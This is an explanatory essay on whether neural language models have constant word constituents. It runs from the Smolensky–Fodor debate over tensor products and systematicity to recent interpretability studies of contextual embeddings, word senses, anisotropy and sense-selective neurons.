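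Recovery is this simple because the two role vectors are perpendicular, so the unwanted binding drops out. If the lover role were (1, 0) and the loved role (0.6, 0.8), the procedure would return John plus 0.6 times Mary, or (2.2, 1.4). Using (1, −0.75) in place of the lover role vector would still recover John exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role. Smolensky proves that such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. That condition fails once there are more roles than the role vectors have entries. The recovered fillers then begin to mix with one another, but the system degrades gradually.

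John's contribution to the total is (1, 1, 2, 2) as lover and (1, −1, 2, −2) as loved one. These two vectors have a cosine of 0, but each is the tensor product of the same vector for John, (1, 2), with a vector for his role. A constituent can therefore look completely different in two contexts while its underlying vector stays constant, so a low cosine between two occurrences of a word is weak evidence that nothing constant underlies them.

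### Fodor and McLaughlin's answer

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They restate the dilemma for Smolensky: if mental processes don't respond to constituents, systematicity remains unexplained, and if they do, the network implements a classical system.

According to Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does. For example, "John" occurs whenever "John loves Mary" does. But a network can be in the state (3, −1, 1, 3) without any of its units being in the state (1, 2), John's vector. An observer can calculate that vector from the sum, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that it can't cause anything because it doesn't occur in the network. In their view, the network represents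 a structure without having one, as a shelf number can represent a book with ten chapters without having chapters.

The coffee remainders fail the same test more plainly. The remainder for coffee in a cup includes a hot brown liquid that is absent from the remainder for coffee in a tree, so none of them is present every time the network represents coffee. They also don't guarantee systematicity. A network that has the pattern for coffee in a cup may lack the different pattern needed for coffee in a can, whereas a classical system would use the same symbol in both.

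It is also doubtful that any of the remainders represents coffee. Lormand reads the cup remainder as representing only something hot and liquid, with a burnt smell, that touches porcelain. On this reading, the pattern has the same meaning in every context but does not mean "coffee". To represent the drink, the granules and the beans as coffee, a network must at least represent them as the same kind of stuff. It might do so with an additional symbol that applies to all three and could be the same in every context.

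Lormand's more general worry is that if "coffee" meant something different in each phrase, its meaning would depend on the phrase's meaning, whereas an explanation by constituents needs the phrase's meaning to depend on its parts. This is a serious problem for the coffee example as Smolensky described it. He said that shared features lead to similar processing, but the example includes no processing, so it can't show that the network treats the three patterns as representing the same substance. Tensor products avoid the problem because John's vector is specified first, and the binding rule then uses it to build the representation of the whole.

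Fodor and McLaughlin raised another objection, which also applies to tensor products. Smolensky can build a network that represents "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but he could just as easily build one that pairs "John loves Mary" with something unrelated, such as their example, "the last of the Mohicans". They argued that connectionists therefore had to explain why systematicity is a law of thought, and not only show that a network can be systematic.

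### Operating on a sentence without taking it apart

The tensor product example contains a reply to the claim that absent constituents can't affect anything. Changing the signs of the second and fourth entries turns the vector for "John loves Mary", (3, −1, 1, 3), into the vector for "Mary loves John", (3, 1, 1, −3). The same operation works for any two names because it swaps the two roles. It depends on the sentence's structure but never produces a vector for John or Mary.

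Chalmers tested the idea on a network that learned its own encoding. The network used a design by Jordan Pollack that compresses three word vectors, 39 numbers in all, into 13 numbers and learns to reconstruct the originals. To encode longer structures, it feeds the compressed vector back in as one of the next three inputs. Chalmers trained it on 125 active sentences and their 125 passive counterparts, such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John".

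A second network then learned to turn the compressed vector of an active sentence directly into that of its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, so the network had not just memorised its training pairs. Another network, trained to turn passives into actives, did equally well.

The result is strong evidence that a network can respond to structure in a code that no designer laid out as separate symbols. Its scope is narrow, though, because the compressing network was trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. Only the second network was tested on new sentences, and these contained no new words and were no longer than the training sentences. Chalmers also conceded that people can learn to form passives without hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

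Lormand doubts that compressed codes can work without classical constituents for long, and compares them to abbreviations. A code for "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar" saves space, but using the belief to plan breakfast requires recovering the cup, the coffee and the sugar, and how they are related. This is plausible for planning breakfast, but Chalmers's passive transformations and the change of signs show that at least some structure-sensitive steps don't require the code to be expanded.

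Chalmers rejected the demand for a law. He argued that it doesn't matter that someone could build a different, unsystematic network, since a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, connectionists needed to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. He thought they had done the first but admitted that they had not done the second. Hadley also rejected the demand, and doubted that any existing connectionist system could have met it. A classical machine would not automatically meet it either, because constituents guarantee systematicity only if the rules that combine them are general, and the machine's grammar might allow "John" only before "loves".

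### How much of the argument survives

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defends the systematicity of thought against critics who denied that thought is systematic at all. Systematicity is hard to doubt for simple sentences like those about John and Mary. The classical explanation of it also works if its rules are general.

The weak point in Fodor and McLaughlin's argument is the claim that there is no reason to expect a network without classical constituents to be systematic. A tensor product network has no classical constituents under their strict definition, yet it is systematic in a principled way, because one binding rule builds both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from the same fillers and roles. Counting the vector for John as a constituent would save the claim, but tensor product networks would then have the constituents that connectionist networks were said to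 lack.

The remaining objection is that such a network merely implements a classical system. Aydede accepts a version of this. He argues that the classical view requires representations with a combinatorial structure and processes that respond to that structure, whether or not the parts are physically present. Tensor product networks would then be a new kind of classical system if they work as connectionists hope. Aydede is probably right that they would count as classical, but it is harder to justify the claim that they would merely implement a classical system. If a network follows the rules only approximately, a purely classical description will leave out its errors, such as the 0.6 of Mary that gets mixed into John when roles overlap. Chalmers also points out that combining representations by rule is only part of what a mind does. A network that did this classically might still recognise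 objects or judge similarity in some other way.

The two sides did not reach agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that the challenge had been met. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor was still arguing against Smolensky, whose vectors by then encoded classical trees.

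### What each side predicts about a trained model

Smolensky's tensor products put a whole sentence into one vector, while a transformer keeps a vector at every token position. If "coffee" is a single token, its static embedding occurs in the model whenever the model reads a sentence containing the word, so the model fully meets Fodor and McLaughlin's condition at the embedding layer. In later layers, the embedding is only one term in a sum, which is the situation they objected to, and experiments have to determine what happens there.

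One could repeat Smolensky's subtraction on the vectors of a trained model, replacing "cup without coffee" with "empty cup" so that the second phrase doesn't contain the word "coffee". The three views predict different results.

| View | Remainders for cup, can and tree | Coffee in a new role |
|---|---|---|
| Classical symbols | the same, or different in ways that later layers ignore | the same symbol in a new place |
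| Tensor products | the same, if coffee has the same role in all three | a different vector, from which a fixed calculation recovers coffee |
| Smolensky's coffee example | different but overlapping | a different vector, from which coffee can be recovered only roughly |

Activation patching could test whether later layers ignore the differences between the remainders. A researcher would insert the coffee remainder from a sentence about a cup into a sentence about a can. If coffee is a constant symbol, the model's predictions about the can's contents should not change. If Smolensky's coffee example is right, the remainder should carry some information about the cup, and the model might predict that the coffee in the can is hot or will spill.

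Tensor products are harder to test because their fit depends heavily on the choice of roles. Smolensky allows a role to be a position in a sequence or something as specific as being next to a particular neighbour. If "in a cup" and "in a can" counted as separate roles, a tensor product with enough dimensions could match almost any set of remainders. McCoy (2025) describes testing whether ordinary trained networks have this structure, even though nobody designed them to, by training a tensor product representation to approximate their vectors. A good fit is the strongest evidence when the researcher chose the roles in advance and the fit extends to combinations of fillers and roles that were not used in training.

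## How much a word's vector changes with its context

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examines whether language models give each word an unlimited number of vectors or only a few, one for each sense. It tests BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built on recurrent networks instead of attention. The test sentences came from a benchmark in which the same words appear in very different settings. For example, "dog" occurs both in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

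### Three measures of contextual change

Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the vectors of the word $w$ at layer $\ell$ in $n$ contexts, then

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j \lt k} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

A self-similarity of 1 means that context does not change the vector's direction. In the two-entry model from the first section, "bank" was (2, 1) in the river sentence and (2, −1) in the savings sentence. Suppose its vector is (2, 0) in a third sentence that gives no clue to the sense. The cosines for the three pairs of vectors are 0.6, 0.89 and 0.89, and the self-similarity is their average, about 0.80.

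Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine similarity between each word's vector in a sentence and the mean of all the word vectors in that sentence. A high value combined with low self-similarity would suggest that context simply makes the vectors of words in the same sentence more similar.

Maximum explainable variance is meant to show how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. It is

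$$\text{MEV}_\ell(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The denominator equals the total squared length of the vectors, and the numerator is the part of it that lies along the single best-fitting direction, the first principal component. For the three "bank" vectors that direction is (1, 0). The squared first entries add up to 12 and the squared second entries to 2, so the result is 12/14, or about 0.86.

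### Anisotropy and its corrections

Ethayarajh found that in almost every layer of the three models, the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. It would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions.

If random words in a layer have an average similarity of 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 varies so much with context that its occurrences are, on average, less alike than different words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure, calculated by applying the same measure to 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors from the same layer.

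Cosines close to 1 are also hard to compare. According to *Lost in State Space* (2026), text vectors made by averaging BERT's word vectors have a typical cosine of about 0.99, while the internal states of Mamba-130M, a model without attention, reach 0.9999. These cosines differ by only about 0.01, but the corresponding angles are about 8 degrees and 0.8 degrees.

Crowding is still common in newer models, though its extent varies widely. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. The extent of crowding is also hard to predict. Feng and colleagues expected two-sided attention to reduce it in their Llama model, but the average similarity between words went up.

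A second remedy is to subtract the mean vector of all words before computing cosines. For example, if two uses of "bank" have the toy vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), their cosine is 0.88. If every word in the vocabulary has a first entry of about 4, subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine falls to −1. If only "bank" has the 4 and the first entries of other words average zero, subtracting the mean leaves the 4 in place and the cosine stays at 0.88. The correction therefore removes what all words share and keeps what is specific to "bank", which is the only part that could be a constant symbol for the word.

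### Layer trends and the 5% figure

After the adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It fell furthest in GPT-2, where the last-layer vectors for two occurrences of the same word were hardly more alike than those for two random words. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which are not ambiguous in the ordinary sense. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes more from the variety of a word's contexts than from the number of its senses.

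The models differed in how similar they made the vectors of words in the same sentence. In ELMo, these vectors became more alike in upper layers. In BERT, they mostly became less alike with depth but stayed more alike than the vectors of random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than the vectors of random words in most layers. Context can therefore change a word's vector a great deal without making it resemble those of neighbouring words.

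In the best-known result, which uses the third measure, the first principal component explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh inferred that the models do not assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors, and that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

However, Ethayarajh's figures do not fit the formula. For vectors of equal length, maximum explainable variance cannot be lower than unadjusted self-similarity, because the average direction alone explains that much of the variance. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than that. Unadjusted maximum explainable variance in those layers should therefore be at least 60%, but Ethayarajh reports about 30%. The most likely explanation is that the software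 first subtracted each word's mean vector, as standard principal component analysis does.

This would change what the 5% means. The mean of the three toy vectors is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so the constant first entry is removed before the calculation starts. On this reading, a low figure means that a word's vectors vary in many directions, and it doesn't measure how large their constant part is.

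Another of Ethayarajh's results suggests that something specific to each word persists across contexts. When the first principal component of a word's vectors in BERT's first layer was used as its static embedding, it scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, a benchmark of word similarity. GloVe, an older method designed to produce static embeddings, scored 0.194. Embeddings made the same way from BERT's last layer also beat GloVe, at 0.233, but those from GPT-2's last layer scored lower, at 0.140.

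### Separation and prediction in recent models

Ethayarajh averaged over all kinds of words, while Scott and colleagues studied only ambiguous ones, using three left-to-right models from 2019 to 2024. They started with 190 candidate homonyms and 97 polysemes, words like "mouse" and "cloud" whose newer meanings grew out of older ones. Checks on tokenization and predictions left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs per model for the measurements. Patching required the word to be in the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs.

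For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors at the ambiguous word. They also multiplied the vectors from every layer by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the patching experiment, they copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the source sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms, with mean distances for GPT-2 and median distances for the other two models.

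| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | Matching tokens after patching: early, middle, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together later, though in Qwen the distance rose again in the last layer. The predictions kept diverging, which Scott and colleagues measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 0 for identical predictions and increases as they become more different. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late ones. Polysemes showed the same pattern as homonyms.

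Vectors that are similar by cosine can still produce very different predictions, because the unembedding matrix can magnify a small difference. Suppose the score for "water" is 3 times the second entry of a toy vector, and the score for "loan" is −3 times that entry. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) are similar by cosine, but the first makes "water" about 400 times as likely as "loan", and the second does the reverse.

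How much the experiment shows about word senses depends on whether the clue comes before or after the ambiguous word. Scott and colleagues extracted and patched the vectors at the ambiguous word, so a clue that comes later cannot affect them. Their "bank for money" and "bank for fishing" sentences therefore have identical vectors at "bank". Most of the pairs they list for patching put the clue first, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". A few pairs in the other set do not. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", so the distance at that word must be zero in every layer. Such pairs lower the measured distances but could not by themselves produce a peak in the middle layers.

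The late-layer patching results are less impressive than they look. A patch after the last layer replaces everything that goes into the prediction at the patched word and affects no other prediction, so a match near 100% is almost guaranteed, whether the two vectors differ in sense, grammar or anything else. The middle-layer results are more informative because the remaining layers can still draw on the original sentence, yet two-thirds or more of the most likely tokens already match those for the other sentence. By mid-depth, the word's vector evidently contains most of the context that matters for predicting the next token.

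It is less clear whether that context amounts to a word sense. Many pairs also change the word's part of speech, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". As a control, Scott and colleagues used reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama the distances for these were much smaller, at 0.11 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.19 in late layers. But the reordered sentences share the same words, while the homonym pairs mostly use different ones. The study lacks a comparison between two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense with different words around it.

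Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the vectors of 100 English homonyms, using ten sentences for each of two senses. They converted the cosine similarities between vectors into angles, corrected them for the similarity of random words, and measured how much closer vectors for the same sense were than vectors for different senses.

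| Model | Largest gap | Layer with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large (two-sided attention) | 25.3° | 12 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9° | 6 of 28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 15.8° | 48 of 48 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9.6° | 9 of 12 |

Llama and Qwen models smaller than the one Scott and colleagues used also showed a rise followed by a decline, so the late shrinkage in those families is probably real. It is doubtful in GPT-2, because GPT-2 XL separated senses best in its final layer. Ethayarajh also found that GPT-2's vectors for random words crowd together in the same upper layers where Scott and colleagues saw their uncorrected distances shrink. Scott and colleagues reply that, in other work, crowding in left-to-right models is worst in the middle layers, where it would hide a peak rather than create one. This supports the peak, but crowding could still have caused GPT-2's late decline.

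Ma and colleagues also found that nearly all the models separated two senses of a word more widely when the senses were different parts of speech, such as a noun and a verb, than when they were the same part of speech. Some of the separation in Scott and colleagues' data is therefore probably due to grammar.

### How much of the word survives

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that the word itself fades only partly from its vector, even though the vector holds so much context. Their first test used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that repeats most of the original's words but means something else. For example, the three could be "The boy fed the dog", "The dog got its food from the boy" and "The dog fed the boy". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer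 to each other than either is to the distractor.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors on this test at every depth, though fewer in their later layers. Models trained to judge similarity did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but they failed often when it changed only an attribute or a relation. These results are indirect evidence about single words, because each sentence's vector was either the average of its token vectors or the vector of its last token. Averages over nearly the same words tend to be similar even if context has changed each word's vector.

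In the second test, which bears directly on single words, Rizwan and colleagues trained one linear map per layer to turn the vector at any token back into something close to that token's static embedding. This worked very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle of the network, and somewhat better again later, before another drop near the end. Because each layer's map is the same for every context, its successes show that the vectors contain information about the token in a form that does not depend on the sentence. Its failures are harder to interpret, because the information could still be there in a form that no linear map can extract. A vector could also identify its token without representing what the word means, so these results don't settle whether models store form and meaning separately.

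The low point is at roughly the depth where Scott and colleagues found the two senses of a word furthest apart, perhaps because context makes up the largest share of the vector there. But the two studies used mostly different models, and Ma and colleagues found that senses were best separated at a much earlier layer in Llama-3.2-3B.

### A finite set of senses or a continuous range

Ethayarajh's results show that models don't have exactly one vector per word sense. If they did, all the vectors of "bank" would fall on a few points. The results don't show whether the vectors form separate clusters, with some variation inside each, or spread out continuously.

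*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) sorted uses of "run" into three clusters, which roughly matched running a program, running on a treadmill and running for office. But the sorting method, k-means, always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, even when the points are evenly spread. A classifier that used the word's path through the layers identified the sense in about 85% of held-out cases, so the sense can be read from the vectors. This doesn't show that the senses form separate clusters, because a classifier can also draw a boundary through a continuous range.

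A harder test is to find a word's senses without labels. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tried this on a sample of text that preserved the natural frequencies of words and senses. No unsupervised method did better than putting all uses of a word into a single cluster. The best existing system scored 73 out of 100, and Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to sort the sentences itself, scored 64. The two Llama models in the study tended to stop doing the task after about 300 sentences.

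The trivial strategy does well partly because many words in ordinary text have only one sense, and others mostly occur in their most common sense. But if senses formed clearly separated clusters, a good algorithm would find one cluster for "water" and two for "bank", and would beat the trivial strategy. So the boundaries between senses are not obvious in the vectors, or at least they don't match those of WordNet, the dictionary that supplied the correct answers. According to *CALE* (2025), the distances between different WordNet senses of one word range widely rather than being mostly large, even in models trained to tell concepts apart. Part of the reason is that WordNet draws very fine distinctions, so some of those senses are very close in meaning.

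Marques and colleagues propose to avoid dictionaries by using the subject of a text as a stand-in for the sense. They would collect "current" from Wikipedia articles on physics, economics and geography, and then compute a silhouette score for two subjects at a time. For each occurrence, let $a$ be its average distance to the other occurrences from the same subject and $b$ its average distance to those from the other subject. Its score is

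$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and a negative score means the occurrence is closer to the other group. The comparison is pairwise because, with three or more groups, the usual formula takes $b$ only from the nearest other group. Two neighbouring subjects would then lower each other's scores, and a third, more remote subject would look unusually distinct.

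In a fair test, the number of senses can't be chosen after seeing the results, and fixing the subjects before extracting any vectors meets this requirement. But subjects differ in vocabulary and style as well as in word senses, so the vectors for "water" might also form separate groups in physics and geography, even though its sense doesn't change. Measuring such words alongside "current" would show how much of the separation comes from the subject alone.

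Human judgments provide a different standard. In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) asked 77 people to rate how related two uses of a word were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The dataset covers 112 ambiguous words in 672 pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". The median rating was 4 for two uses of the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polyseme and 0 for different senses of a homonym.

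Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how well the vectors of the Pythia models predict these ratings. Pythia models read left to right, so the test used only the nouns, where the clue to the sense always comes just before the word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the best layer, cosine distance between the vectors explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for a model with 14 million parameters, 52% for one with 410 million and 60% for one with 6.9 billion. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64%.

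Rivière and Trott also traced at least part of the change in the vector at "lamb" to particular attention heads, which copy in information from "marinated" or "friendly". In the smallest model, one head at the ambiguous noun gave the preceding clue an average attention weight of 0.76. Disabling the heads that attended most to the clue made the vectors worse at predicting the ratings, especially in that model.

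The human ratings show both sharp jumps and gradual differences. In a later analysis of the same word pairs, *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) reports that whether two uses shared a dictionary sense was the best predictor of their rating, well ahead of the distance between BERT's vectors. Trott and Bergen found that cosine distances in BERT and ELMo made two uses of the same sense look less alike than people judged them to be, and unrelated senses of a homonym look more alike. The distances also didn't reliably distinguish homonyms from polysemes. People seem to treat senses more like categories than these older models did. The larger Pythia models come much closer to human ratings, but distances can predict ratings well without jumping sharply between senses.

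Overall, the vectors look like an uneven continuum, with related senses shading into one another and unrelated ones further apart, but no clean gaps. This is a difficulty for the view that "lamb" expresses two atomic concepts with nothing in common. An atomist could still say that the intermediate ratings and distances reflect knowledge that the meat comes from the animal.

### Why a changing vector can have a constant part

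It is tempting to conclude from all this variation that a word makes no constant contribution to its vectors. That does not follow. Suppose every vector of a word is the sum of two perpendicular parts, $v_j = c + s_j$, where $c$ is the same in every context and $s_j$ depends on the rest of the sentence. Let $c$ have length 1, let every $s_j$ have length 3, and let the $s_j$ be perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two of the word's vectors is then

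$$\cos(v_j, v_k) = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 3^2} = 0.1$$

By this measure, the word's vector changes almost completely between contexts. But its dot product with $c$ is exactly 1 in every context, so a later layer could recover the constant part without error.

The same example also gives the 5% figure. With 21 contexts, subtracting the word's mean vector removes $c$ and leaves variation spread evenly over 20 directions, so the first principal component explains 1/20, or 5%, of the variance. If $c$ had length 10 instead of 1, the cosine would rise to 0.92, but the explained variance would still be 5%.

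The design of a transformer gives some reason to expect real vectors to have such a constant part, since each layer adds to the running vector and the static embedding is normally one of the terms in the sum. Rizwan and colleagues' linear maps can identify the token from its vector at later layers, though less reliably around the middle. But a part that identifies the token "bank" is the same for rivers and for money, and an atomist needs two concepts there. The atomist therefore needs a part that the vectors for "bank" share in all sentences about river banks and lack in sentences about savings banks.

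Ma and colleagues found that two uses of a word were more alike when they shared a sense than when they didn't, which is early evidence that a word's vector reflects its sense. The similarity might instead come from topic, since sentences about river banks also tend to mention water, mud and boats. A better test would include sentences in which sense and topic conflict, such as one about a savings bank that sponsors a boat race.

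Part of a word's representation could still be constant even if no constant direction is found. Smolensky's tensor products combine the vector for "John" with a vector for his role, so a search for one fixed direction would miss it, but a method that took the role into account would find it.

A constant part of the vector matters only if later layers use it. Scott and colleagues' patches copy the whole vector, so they can't distinguish a change in a constituent from a change in its surroundings. A researcher could instead estimate the shared part from one set of sentences, replace only that part in new sentences, and check whether the model's predictions about the bank change while those about the boats do not.

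## What stays the same when a word changes its meaning

If the vectors for "bank" have a part that stays constant across contexts, that part could represent either the word or a concept. If it represents the concept of a river bank, it should also be present in the vectors for "shore", which means nearly the same thing.

Ait Hou and Hwa compared how a shared word and a shared meaning affect the similarity of a model's feed-forward neuron activity. They used 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which annotators marked the dictionary sense of each word. They chose two clearly different senses per word, with about ten sentences for each, and measured how similar the neuron activity was at the chosen words in pairs of sentences. Each pair had the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings. The cosine similarities in this table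 are invented to show the design.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | savings "bank" and savings "bank": 0.50 | savings "bank" and river "bank": 0.42 |
| Different words | river "bank" and "shore": 0.28 | "bank" and "piano": 0.20 |

The real averages fell in the same order in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two uses of one word with different meanings were more alike than two words with the same meaning. To measure the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa define a lexical contribution ratio:

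$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

where each $M$ is an average similarity. With the invented numbers, $R$ is (0.42 − 0.28)/(0.50 − 0.20), or about 0.47. In LLaMA-2-70B the two similarities in the numerator were 0.117 and 0.076 and the ratio was 0.45, so the whole range in the denominator was only about 0.09.

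The share of the overlap that comes from the word has to be calculated from the ratio. If a shared word adds $L$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds $S$, then $R = (L-S)/(L+S)$, and the word's share is $(1+R)/2$. A ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to about 65%. This calculation assumes that the two contributions add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found an interaction of less than 0.04 in every model, which could still be a large part of a range of 0.09.

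Seven of the nine models process text from left to right, which raises the ratio, because the clue to a word's sense often comes after the word in ordinary sentences. In BERT, which uses context on both sides of a word, the ratio fell to 0.21. In ELECTRA, the other model that does this, it fell to 0.25 in the middle layers but rose back to 0.54 in the last. Some of the share that seems to come from meaning may come from grammar, because synonyms have the same part of speech and randomly chosen words may not.

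The size of the effect also depends on the test material. With 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio fell only from 0.98 to 0.57. That puts the word's share in the last layer at about 79%, compared with 65% in the first result, though Ait Hou and Hwa call the two results a close match. The newest model tested, LLaMA-2, dates from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models.

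### What the static embedding contributes

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not merely inherited from the token embeddings. As a baseline, they computed the same ratio from the static embeddings alone. Two occurrences of one token have identical static embeddings, so both same-word similarities are 1 and the ratio becomes

$$R = \frac{1 - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{1 - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

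This is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar static embeddings than unrelated words do.

| Model | Static embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The argument depends on the first layer of the left-to-right models, where the ratio is slightly above the baseline. In GPT-2, the ratio is 0.63 by the second layer and stays below the baseline after that. In BERT and ELECTRA, it starts below the baseline. These figures better fit a simpler account in which the layers gradually dilute the static embedding with context. The constant part would then be real, but it would mostly reflect a transformer's design rather than a concept the model had learned to keep constant.

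### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa also sorted individual neurons by how strongly their activity depends on the word's sense. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its average activity in the two senses by its typical spread within a sense. A neuron that averages 3 in sentences about savings banks and 1 in sentences about river banks, with a spread of 0.8, scores 2.5. They call neurons above 2 sense-selective and active neurons below 0.5 sense-blind.

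In every layer of the 12-layer models, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. The researchers also searched, without using sense labels, for the neurons that respond most reliably to one word. In GPT-2, 67% of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

Probes trained on the selective neurons identified a word's sense with 91% accuracy, compared with 42% for probes trained on the sense-blind neurons. Probes on either group identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Part of the gap in sense accuracy is expected, because the researchers chose the groups by how much the neurons' activity differed between senses. On a separate set of 20 words, sense accuracy was 84% with the sense-blind neurons and 90% with the selective ones. Unless much of that 84% comes from guessing the more common sense, neurons that seem sense-blind individually must together carry a good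 deal of information about the sense.

To test what the neurons do, Ait Hou and Hwa used ablation. For 53 words, they removed groups of 142 neurons from GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

| Neurons removed | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
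| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, but the one for sense A is weaker because removing random neurons changed the perplexity by a similar amount in the other direction. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons disturbed the predictions three to five times as much as removing other groups of the same size. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, that ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1.

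Even random groups of neurons encode the word's identity, so removing the 142 sense-blind neurons leaves plenty of others that encode it. The small effect of removing them therefore does not show that the model makes no use of the word's identity.

### Word-form directions

The constant part of a word's representation may lie along directions in activation space rather than in particular neurons. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activity for a synonym from the average activity for the word, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, lowered the lexical contribution ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. The paper's main text reports these percentages as the reduction in the gap between same-word and synonym similarity, but its detailed results show that the gap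 shrank by about 60% and 66%. After they removed 50 directions, the representations of synonyms were more alike than those of two senses of one word.

The paper also reports that same-word similarity rises and synonym similarity falls, which would widen the gap between them. The reported sizes fit if same-word similarity falls and synonym similarity rises instead.

This is good evidence that the differences between words and their synonyms are concentrated in a few directions, but weaker evidence that these directions hold only word form. Subtracting "shore" from "bank" may leave traces of the financial sense of "bank" as well as its spelling. And because the directions come from the differences between words and their synonyms, removing them is bound to make synonyms more alike.

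### Word senses in sparse autoencoders

The overlap carries over to SAEs. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 33% of the active latents in GPT-2, and 19 to 36% in Pythia-410M, were active at similar strengths for both senses of a word. Increasing the GPT-2 dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 latents made little difference.

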